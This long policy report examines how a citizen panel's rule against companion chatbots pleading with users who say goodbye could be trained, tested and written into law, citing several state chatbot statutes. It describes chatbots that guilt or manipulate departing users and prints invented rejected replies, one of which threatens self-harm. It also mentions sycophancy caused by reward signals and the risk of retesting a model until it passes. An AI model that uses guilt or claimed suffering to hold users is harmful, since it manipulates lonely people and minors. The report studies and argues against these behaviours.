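In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles collected from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Participants had instructions and a page of common questions but no expert briefing, so this was a collective dialogue rather than a mini-public.

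They used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples of useful ones, seven of them based on principles Anthropic already used. Participants added 1,127 more. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not deliver, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. They would presumably have removed a limit on notifications too, because the app sends those, not the model. A panel on companion AI would need to pass such proposals to the people who design the app.

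To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score that rewards agreement across groups. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, two in this case. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with the statement:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only one person in each group had voted, and both had agreed, the score would be 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, instead of 1.

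Suppose two groups, of 58 and 38 people, vote on two statements.

| | Group of 58 | Group of 38 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 49 agree: 50/60 = 0.83 | 19 agree: 20/40 = 0.50 | 68 | 0.42 |
| Second statement | 41 agree: 42/60 = 0.70 | 27 agree: 28/40 = 0.70 | 68 | 0.49 |

A simple count would rank the statements equally. The second scores higher because only half of the smaller group supports the first. Neither would have made it into the public's constitution, where the lowest score was 0.723. If two groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85 percent support in each to reach that score. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and had no principled reason for it.

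*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly fair, because the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If five of the 58 people in the larger group have a companion chatbot, and all five reject a statement that everybody else supports, the statement still scores 0.88. A convenor that wanted the score to protect companion users would have to treat them as a separate group.

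The last step was to reword each statement as an instruction for comparing two replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". For the goodbye rule, the instruction might be "Choose the response that makes less use of guilt or claimed suffering to keep a user who has said goodbye." This weakens the rule slightly, because the panel banned these tactics for minors, while a comparison only favours the milder of two replies, even if both use them. Training on comparisons can make the tactics rarer, but somebody still has to test how often they occur.

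### What did training on the public's principles change?

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces many of the human ratings in post-training with ratings from an AI. First the model criticises and rewrites its own replies against a list of principles, and trains on the improved versions. Then it writes pairs of replies, and an AI picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle from the list. Another model learns from those choices how to score replies, and the original model learns to write replies that score well.

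Huang, Liao and colleagues trained two models in this way, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. Its model showed less bias than the other on all nine kinds of stereotype in a standard test, and the two were practically equal on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful. (The raters also compared how harmful the models were, but the paper labels that score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model did better.)

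The experiment shows that a developer can use principles from the public without making a model less capable. The researchers left the model to settle conflicts between principles by itself, and they had no direct measure of whether it followed any particular one. *C3AI* (2025) points out the same gap. It also cites earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour, which is encouraging for a rule as narrow as the one on goodbyes.

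### Which public preferences did OpenAI adopt?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different approach. OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge replies rather than write principles. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

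OpenAI turned those gaps into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and did the same. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Noticing indirect signs also matters when a user writes "Thank you for everything. Goodbye."

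The company adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. It weighed risks that the participants had not considered, such as political persuasion aimed at individuals on a huge scale. It also acknowledges that participants judged erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional reliance. These are reasonable grounds for caution about a ranking exercise that asked people to judge one reply at a time, but they would be weaker grounds for rejecting the advice of a panel that had spent two weekends on those trade-offs.

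OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant. For the goodbye rule, panel members could make that check in one of their short online sessions. They would read the developer's wording and mark any example where following it would give the wrong result.

### What do current specifications say about emotional reliance?

Each rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override rules at the top two levels, called root and system, but developers and users can change many of the defaults below them. In the October 2025 version, the root-level section "Respect real-world ties" forbids relationships that undermine the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". Under the same section, the model may not start flirting or escalate emotional closeness. In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings.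 An acceptable reply is warm and asks nothing of the user, while an unacceptable one claims a special connection and says "you mean the world to me".

None of the four examples in that section involves a goodbye. In a later post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Pleading with someone who wants to log off seems to conflict with that. In December 2025, OpenAI also added principles for users under 18, including one to encourage offline relationships.

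Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation than on separate rules. Anthropic accepts that people may turn to Claude for emotional support, and asks Claude to show that it cares about their having other support too. Claude should also not manipulate users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions, even if an operator wants it to.

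Either company could argue that it already forbids the worst goodbyes. But a tester with only these documents would struggle to decide whether "Wait, please don't go!" breaks them. The panel's list of examples would settle cases like that.

The panel's decision for adults would be hard to fit into OpenAI's levels. The members wanted pleading to be off unless the user turns it on. A user-level default wouldn't guarantee this, because the company that builds the app can override such defaults and could turn pleading on for everyone. OpenAI would have to write a root-level or system-level rule that prohibits pleading unless an adult user has asked for it. System level would also suit the ban for minors, because OpenAI uses that level for rules that depend on a user's age. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher its level, so a panel should expect more resistance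 to this version than to a user-level default.

### How would the goodbye rule become training data?

A developer could start with pairs of replies that differ in whether they follow the rule. These pairs are invented.

| Situation | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| An adult says good night | "Good night! I want to hear how the wedding goes." | "Good night, then. I'll just sit here by myself." |
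| An adult who has turned on a clingy character says good night | "Already? Fine, go. I'll be sulking until tomorrow." | "If you log off, I'll hurt myself." |
| A 14-year-old asks for a clingy character, then says good night | "Good night, and good luck in the test." | "Already? Fine, go. I'll be sulking until tomorrow." |
| A user who wanted a reminder says good night | "Good night. Don't forget your tablets." | "Good night." |
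| A user who has talked about dying says goodbye | "Are you thinking of killing yourself? Stay while I find you a crisis line." | "Goodbye. Take care of yourself." |

In the first pair, both replies are friendly and about the same length. If the preferred replies were always shorter and cooler than the rejected ones, the model might learn to be curt with everyone who leaves. The reply about sulking is right in the second row and wrong in the third, which teaches the model that age matters. The model can apply this only if the app passes on the user's age and settings, so the rule depends partly on the app. The last two pairs teach the model when to say more than goodbye.

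A panel might write 50 such pairs. The developer could then use a language model to produce several thousand variations and ask members to check a random sample.

Developers would then train a separate model on the pairs to score replies, as in Constitutional AI. If one reply scores *a* and the other *b*, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). For example, a reply that scores two points higher than the other has a predicted 88 percent chance of being preferred.

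The goodbye pairs would be a tiny part of what shapes the scores. Other signals, especially ratings from users who enjoy being begged to stay, can push the scores the opposite way. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts OpenAI's finding that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made a model more sycophantic. A developer would have to check that such signals don't cancel out the panel's examples.

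### Why might the panel's reasons matter as much as its rule?

Even when the training examples are correct, a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. OpenAI gives this as one reason its models don't fully match its specification. After training on the pairs above, a model might avoid sounding lonely whenever a user writes "good night" but still plead with a user who writes "gotta run".

Teaching a model the reasons for a panel's rule may help it follow the rule. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train on documents about Anthropic's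 constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, sounded less hopeful seven months later. The team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because teaching a model reasons may generalize better than giving it examples and still not generalize far enough, particularly to a companion app with thousands of characters.

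The panel reasoned that once a user has decided to leave, a company should not use their sympathy to change their mind. A developer could train a model on that idea with examples that don't involve chatbots. For instance, a user might ask whether it is fair that a friend sulks whenever the user leaves a party early, and the model would explain what is wrong with using guilt in that way. This is close to the advice training that worked for Kutasov and colleagues, though nobody has tried it on goodbyes.

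The reason also affects which new cases the model gets right. A model that had learned it might avoid writing a notification that the character has been crying, even if no example mentioned notifications, but the reason would not rule out the offer of "one more thing". A broader reason, that a company should not work against a user's decision, would cover both.

Members may also support one rule for different reasons, and a developer who writes a single summary could leave some of those reasons out. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's collective alignment work, includes about 15,000 criteria that participants rated or wrote for judging replies to 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views. For a panel of 40, the developer could keep every reason and record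 how many members gave it.

### How would a developer test the result?

Researchers have built several tests of companion behaviour. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) has 368 prompts based on Reddit users' accounts of their own experiences. It labels replies that keep users engaged beyond what they need, or that present the AI as better than human company.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, some written by real ChatGPT users and others adapted from those messages. An AI grader checked the replies against nine requirements, including a ban on "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 did best, breaking the requirements in 13.8 percent of checks, compared with 28.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. These rates are much higher than users would normally see, because the researchers picked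 messages that older models had failed on. Models that reasoned for longer before replying did no better, so a developer can't expect a more capable model to fix the problem by itself.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in an automatically graded test of emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who judged replies to such conversations found a smaller improvement, with 42 percent fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models, which may account for some of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to have people check an automatic grader.

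None of these tests measures whether a chatbot follows the goodbye rule. In *EUDAIMONIA*, an engagement hook could be an ordinary follow-up question, so a chatbot could fail the test without pleading. A panel could publish its own test on Weval, a site run by the Collective Intelligence Project, where people can write prompts and criteria and see how different models do. The organisation also wants to use its Global Dialogues in testing. But Agnew, its research director, says early work has focused on whether models can predict how different groups would answer, which would not show whether a chatbot pleads.

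Suppose the developer writes 1,000 test farewells, all different from the training examples. The panel has asked that no more than 2 percent of replies break the rule. The grader finds 12 breaches, or 1.2 percent.

That result does not show that the model meets the limit. A different 1,000 farewells would have produced a somewhat different count, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 percent. The true rate is probably below 2 percent, but the test can't rule out a slightly higher one. With 11 breaches, the interval would have ended just under 2 percent. The developer could run a larger test. If 2,000 farewells produced 24 breaches, the rate would be the same but the interval would end at about 1.8 percent.

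Members should know what these percentages mean for a user before they choose a limit. Someone who says good night to a companion every day would get about seven guilt-inducing replies a year at 2 percent, and about four at 1.2 percent.

**Can the grader be trusted?** A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable replies will report about ten breaches in 1,000 replies from a model that never pleads. Panel members can catch that mistake in minutes by reading the 12 flagged replies. Missed breaches are harder to find. Even if members read 300 unflagged replies and found nothing wrong, up to 1 percent of all unflagged replies could still be breaches, enough to push the total over the limit.

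The panel members could grade the replies in the final test themselves. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 short replies take about five and a half hours to read, or a little over half an hour per person if ten members split them. The developer would still need an automatic grader for the many tests it runs during training.

Members won't always agree. Even the expert clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed between 71 and 77 percent of the time. In the follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues, scores based on the public's criteria predicted an individual's choice between two replies only a little over 60 percent of the time, but matched the crowd's ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. So at least three members should read each doubtful reply and decide by majority, and the developer should compare the grader's judgment with the majority verdict rather than with any one member's.

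The developer needs a second set of farewells that call for more than a goodbye, such as those from users in danger. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by replying "Bye" to everyone.

### Why could a chatbot pass the test and still plead?

In tests, the farewell usually comes at the start of a conversation or after a few messages, but companion users may have been talking to the same character for months. A language model's output depends on all the text it is given. If that text includes 300 affectionate messages in which the character has often complained of being lonely, the model is likely to produce another complaint.

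Huang, Zhu and colleagues found that models broke their requirements more often in conversations of two to five turns than in replies to opening messages. They selected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply met the requirements and a later one didn't, so the size of the increase may not be typical. But they also cite research in which most humanlike behaviour appeared only after several turns. All of the conversations they tested were far shorter than a year of talking to a companion.

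Better test material would come from long conversations that users have donated. The developer could cut each one off just after the user says goodbye and have the new model write the next reply. In very long conversations, the beginning may no longer fit in the model's input. If a user asked in January for a character that never pleads, that request could be missing by March. The app should store the request as a setting and include it in the input for every reply.

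Custom characters can also cause a test to miss breaches. A companion company might tell the model to play a jealous girlfriend who can't stand being alone, which forces the model to choose between staying in character and following the rule. Testing the model without a system prompt would miss this problem, and so would averaging across characters. Suppose the developer tests 50 characters with 20 farewells each. If 49 characters never plead and the jealous one pleads in 12 of its 20 farewells, the overall rate is only 1.2 percent, yet people who talk to that character would hear a plea most times they say goodbye. The confidence interval would also be misleading, because it assumes that breaches occur independently across farewells.

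The developer should therefore report the rate for the worst characters as well as the average, and test some characters that people have written to provoke pleading. Because the developer can't test every character that users will invent, the app could also have a second model check each reply to a goodbye before the user sees it, and request a new reply if the first breaks the rule.

All this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model can train it to plead again, or may never apply the rule. *EUDAIMONIA* tested open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models, which broke its requirements in around 60 percent of checks and showed no clear improvement over time.

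### Who decides whether to release the model?

At present the developer decides what score a model must reach. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models, but it did not name a passing score. Without one, managers who are keen to launch can decide after the test that 1.2 percent is good enough.

The developer should therefore commit to the limit, the size of the test and the response to each outcome before anyone sees a result. After 12 breaches, it could run the larger test, retrain the model, or release it only in apps that check replies to goodbyes. It should not keep adjusting the model and repeating a 1,000-farewell test until one version passes. A model that pleads exactly 2 percent of the time has about a 2 percent chance of producing 11 breaches or fewer, but if ten such versions each take the test, the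 chance that at least one passes is nearly one in five. The final test should also use farewells never used in training. Huang, Zhu and colleagues kept their multi-turn conversations private for this reason. The same two models did best on both the public messages and the private ones, so they had not merely learned the published answers.

Some harms would appear only after release. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classifies the risks of AI companionship, including outcomes such as isolation from friends and a divorce the AI contributed to. No test of single replies can detect those outcomes. But a developer can look for new kinds of plea in conversations that users agree to share, and ask the panel to judge them at its next online session. The developer could then use the members' verdicts to train the next model, keeping some back to test it.

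## How can a panel's rule be made binding on companies?

A company that trains its model not to plead with users can undo that training in the next version, so a panel's rule is secure only if someone outside the company can enforce it. Washington State has passed a law similar to the goodbye rule for users under 18, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. American legislators have aimed such limits at minors, apparently without input from any citizen panel.

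### Which limits need more than training?

Training can't enforce a limit that depends on the clock, the user's real age or the price, because the app handles all three. Most of the alternatives to training are in two recent state laws, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and California's Adam's Law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

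| Limit | What training can do | What the company has to do | Example in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits | Make the model treat a known minor differently | Find out the user's age | California: check ages, or give everyone most of the child protections |
| Reminders | Stop the character from contradicting them | Show them on time | Washington: an AI notice every three hours, or every hour for minors |
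| Notifications | Keep guilt out of the wording | Decide whether to send them | California: off for minors unless a parent turns them on |
| Session length | Make the character accept the ending | End the session | California: one hour at a time and two hours a day for minors, unless a parent changes it |
| Paid intimacy | Stop the character from asking for gifts | Decide what costs money | Washington: no purchases presented to minors as necessary to keep the relationship |
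| Change or withdrawal | Make the character explain it honestly | Give notice, refunds or copies of conversations | Neither law |

California's daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who has used up two hours on one app can open another. The main trials of chatbots didn't compare session limits, so choosing one hour is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a panel could make that judgement as well as a legislature could.

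Paid intimacy needs two rules, one for what the character says and one for what the company charges for. Training can stop a character from telling a lonely user that a gift would prove their love, but the company decides whether affectionate replies cost extra. Some panel members might object only to the character pressing users for gifts, and accept the extra charge.

### What did Character.AI's bankruptcy leave unanswered?

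The last row of the table became a practical problem in October 2026. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October and sought to sell or license all or most of its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December it announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale included the brand, the apps and the AI models, but still needed the court's approval.

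Character.AI's buyer was less than three weeks old. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, and named the investment firm Octave Advisors only after the judge made disclosure a condition. State attorneys general said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Character.AI says that user data will move to the new owner but that the accounts and data of under-18s will not. That promise depends on knowing who is under 18, and a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may well be classed as an adult.

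No training rule could have helped these users, because training a model never to plead with them doesn't determine who may buy two years of their private conversations or how much warning they should get. A panel could ask companies to give users 60 days' notice, a copy of their conversations and a chance to delete them before any transfer.

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sought protections of this kind by setting nine conditions for the handling of user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract. The court could still impose conditions when it approved the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knew how the company had built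 them. A model trained on a user's conversations may keep some of what it learned even if the conversations are deleted.

The case also shows the risk of relying on promises. Jones recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". A company that buys assets in a bankruptcy generally takes on only the obligations that it accepts or the court imposes, so it might not be bound by such a promise, or by a voluntary pledge to follow a panel's advice. A statutory duty is more likely to survive a sale. Washington's law, for example, applies to anyone who "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot, which would include a new owner.

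### What does the law cover now?

Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls California's first companion law the first comprehensive state effort to regulate these products for minors. That law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), mainly concerns disclosure and suicide prevention. Later laws deal more directly with attachment. Oregon's, for example, requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. The broadest list of forbidden features is in New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which the governor signed in October 2026 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

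| Law and start date | Attachment features it limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, January 2026 | None directly, but minors get a break reminder every three hours | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California Adam's Law, main duties from July 2027 | For minors: notifications, memory, long sessions, claims of emotion, romance, flattery, discouraging breaks | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; harmed children can sue |
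| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | For minors: pleading, romance, excessive praise, prompts to return, appeals for money | State consumer protection law |
| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | For minors: simulated romance and emotional dependence | Users can sue for a sum set by the law |
| New York Article 47, November 2025 | None directly, but users get regular AI notices | Attorney general |
| New York S9051B, January 2027 | For minors: claims of emotion, emotional appeals, flattery, personal relationships, use of personal details after 12 hours | Attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |

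Adam's Law may leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. It repeals the break reminders and other duties towards known minors in SB 243, and because the repeal has no delayed start, it appears to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new duties begin on 1 July. Between those dates, neither law would require companies to remind Californian minors to take breaks, though another law might.

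The new audits will also not cover many companies that specialise in companionship. The first audits are due by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI, whose platform received a winning bid of just over $32 million, would presumably have been exempt. Exempt companies still have to follow the other rules, but nobody independent has to check that they do.

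New York's law goes well beyond companion apps, covering almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation unless the system can discuss only a narrow business purpose. Even adults can't use the forbidden features until the company has checked their age. The Business Council of New York State objected, in a memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools. That overstates what the law requires, but the worry is reasonable. The forbidden features include "personal opinions", so a chatbot that told a 16-year-old which essay title it preferred might break the law. Some companies may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to comply.

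Federal action could weaken state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal law to override many of them. He said the federal law should leave child-safety rules alone, so a state goodbye rule for minors is less likely to be overridden than one for adults.

Outside the United States, China's internet regulator came closest to a goodbye rule for everyone. Its draft rules on humanlike AI services, published in December 2025, would forbid companies that offer emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. They would also require companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to give advance notice or make a public statement when withdrawing a feature. The regulator invited public comments but didn't consult a panel.

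The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. But the prohibition applies only if the technique causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". A companion that pleads with a user to stay an extra minute at bedtime would hardly meet that threshold, although months of such pleading might.

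Britain and Australia regulate content more than attachment. Britain's Parliament designed the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so it is poorly suited to private chats with a companion. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, but it needs a duty to enforce, which the government's planned limits for under-18s could provide. Australia's industry codes, which took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026, require companies to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material. Industry bodies drafted the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner enforces them with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

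### Where could a panel have fitted in?

The California State Senate credits Adam's Law to lawmakers, families, children's advocates and safety experts. Bereaved parents and specialists have a strong claim to be heard, but they aren't representative of the population, and neither are the companies that lobbied on the bill.

Virginia's process has a more obvious place for a panel. Kira Allmann, chief policy analyst at JCOTS, describes it in Hendrix's (2026) interview, *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. Two bills on companion chatbots and minors failed in the 2026 session, and legislators sent them to JCOTS for study. Its 12 legislators have two full-time staff, who mostly summarise published research and set out options. The legislators can then introduce a better bill in the next session.

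This is a sensible way to find out what researchers know. But Allmann's team can't learn from published studies whether Virginians would accept a clingy character for adults, or what a company should owe users when it closes. A panel could meet while the staff review the research, and report to the same 12 people. Two staff could not both write the reports and organise a panel, so the legislature would have to pay a university or a specialist organisation to run the panel.

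### Which route would give a panel's rule most force?

A panel's recommendation could become a duty in at least five ways. The speeds below are rough estimates and start when the panel reports.

| Route | Who enforces it | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company; a consumer regulator may act if it breaks a public promise | Weeks | The company can withdraw it, and a buyer may not inherit it |
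| Duty to adopt or explain | A regulator that checks for an answer | Months, once a law creates the duty | A company can give a poor reason and change nothing |
| Regulator's code | The regulator | About a year, if it already has the power | Companies can lobby the regulator for years |
| Statute | Prosecutors, an attorney general or users in court | One to three years | Legislators may change the rule, and correcting it takes another law |
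| Condition set by an app store or public purchaser | The store or purchaser | Weeks to months | A store can drop it at will, and governments buy few companions |

A duty to adopt a panel's rule or explain why not would be a modest improvement on a pledge. After its 2023 forum, Meta gave no reason for letting its chatbots offer romance, which most participants hadn't wanted. Such a duty would have required it to publish a reason, which journalists and legislators could then have judged.

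California's experience shows how a rule can change before it becomes law. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. OpenAI and the campaign group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, but put it on hold after other campaigners criticised its contents and the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the next bill as it stood on 1 July 2026, when it would have required annual audits of every operator. By the time the governor signed it in September, the bill required audits every two years and exempted smaller companies.

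Other parts became stricter over the same ten weeks. The July version had banned notifications only at certain hours and did not mention simulated romantic interest. Legislators can therefore improve a panel's rule as well as weaken it. The panel should still get to comment on the final wording, because small changes can defeat the rule's purpose.

App stores could act fastest, since a companion app removed from the iPhone's App Store loses many of its customers. But Apple and Google would be choosing which panels to obey, and the Grok app's 12-and-over rating suggests that store ratings can be a weak safeguard. When public bodies buy companions, for example for care homes, they have a clearer mandate. They could put the goodbye rule in the contract and refuse to pay a supplier that broke it.

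A regulator's code is probably the best way to bind companies to a rule that needs regular revision, provided a legislature has first given the regulator the power. New York has done this for minors with a law that lets the attorney general add any design feature that "simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship" to the list of forbidden features. The attorney general could ask a panel which features belong on the list and then adopt its answer by regulation, without waiting for another bill.

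### What would the goodbye rule look like as law?

A rule from the Washington State Legislature is one starting point. If a company knows that a user is a minor, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account.

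The law covers more situations than the panel's rule, which applied only when a user said goodbye. It also deals with some of the hard cases. A notification saying that the character has been crying would probably count as prompting the user to return for companionship, which the law restricts separately. The offer of "one more thing" is less clear because it simulates no distress, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it discourages the user from taking a break.

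The bill misplaces the word "guilt", though, by applying it to emotions the chatbot simulates. A message like "After everything I've done for you, you're leaving?" is meant to make the user feel guilty. A court would probably treat it as simulated abandonment, but a panel's examples would have exposed the problem before the bill passed.

A version that followed the panel's votes might read:

1. When a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, use the service less or close their account, a companion chatbot must not claim or imply that it suffers because of that choice, or blame the user for it. This includes messages sent after the user has left.
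2. An adult may turn such replies on. The setting must start off, and no setting may allow threats of self-harm.
3. A chatbot may ask a user who shows signs of being in danger to stay while it offers outside help.
4. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent breaches. Its measures are not reasonable if more than 2 percent of replies break the rule in the regulator's test.
5. The regulator must publish examples of replies that do and do not break the rule, and have a citizen panel review them every two years.

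American courts can strike down a law for vagueness if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. The panel's original wording banned guilt and claims of suffering used "to keep" a user, which would have invited arguments about whether a language model can intend anything. The legal version refers only to the words and when they appear. The term "imply" is still uncertain, since "Wait, please don't go!" might or might not count as implying something forbidden, so the published examples matter. By comparison, New York's law forbids "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either.

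Companion chatbots are harder to define. MultiState notes that Oregon and Washington both struggled to distinguish them from customer service bots. The boundary matters less than usual for this rule, because there is no good reason for a bank's chatbot to express sadness when a customer logs off.

The regulator could gather evidence of a breach by creating test accounts and saying goodbye 200 times. A single screenshot can prove that a chatbot pleaded, but not that the company failed to take reasonable measures. An app exactly at the 2 percent limit would give nine or more replies that broke the rule in only about one such test in 50, so a result that high would be good evidence against the company. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, Chai had the lowest rate among the five apps that tried to hold users back. At that rate, it would have produced about 27 breaches if every such reply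 broke the rule.

Large penalties are useful only if someone can bring a case. If a company negligently let its app plead with 10,000 children in California, and a court decided that this discouraged them from taking breaks, the penalty could reach $50 million, more than the winning bid for Character.AI's platform. But a child suing for emotional harm alone would have to show serious distress. In Washington, injured users can seek an injunction, their losses and up to triple damages, with a cap of $25,000, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. But the state's consumer law limits private suits to injuries to "business or property", which would not cover a teenager's lost sleep. The attorney general would probably have to bring most cases about apps that plead with users.

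The most serious legal risk in the United States is that a panel's rule could violate free speech, because it restricts words for what they express. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that the constitution gives chatbots limited protection. It relies partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 case about social media that protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, decides what to say. The committee also cites a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user. In that case, a Florida judge rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the claim proceed as one about a defective product.

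Neither authority settles the question, because Barrett was writing only for herself and the Florida case ended in a settlement. The committee wasn't neutral, since its chair co-authored the bill. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and companies will cite that decision.

A developer could also argue that its chatbot's words do reflect human choices, because its staff wrote a specification and trained the model to follow it. This argument becomes stronger the more carefully the company does so, which means a company that trained its model on a panel's principles might have a better claim to constitutional protection than one that let its model say anything.

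The goodbye rule has a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge because it is narrow. It applies at one moment, leaves adults a choice and resembles existing rules that stop companies from making subscriptions hard to cancel. Misleading commercial statements also get no First Amendment protection, and a paid product's claim that it will be miserable alone is arguably misleading, though a judge might find that everyone understands a character's lines as fiction. New York's bans on opinions and flattery look more vulnerable because they cover so much ordinary conversation. If a court struck them down, the rest of the law could survive because New York, like California and Washington, included a severability clause.

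### Would users or companies get round it?

Some users will move to services that ignore the law, or run a model on their own computers. How many do so depends on what the rule takes away. A ban on romance would give people in chatbot relationships a strong reason to leave, but few adults would change apps because a chatbot's pleading was off by default, since they could turn it back on in the settings.

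Self-hosting is also less of a problem, because the panel's objection hardly applies to it. Someone who runs a model at home and asks it to beg them to stay has chosen that behaviour, and no company profits from the extra time they spend talking to it.

Foreign apps are a bigger concern, particularly for minors. New York's law applies to any user in the state, wherever the company is based, but an attorney general can't easily collect a fine from a small developer abroad. App stores and payment companies could cut off such a developer, though it might still operate through a website. The Canadian youth assembly's warning about age checks is a reason to focus mainly on changing what the popular apps do by default, since keeping teenagers out of them could send the most determined ones to worse services.

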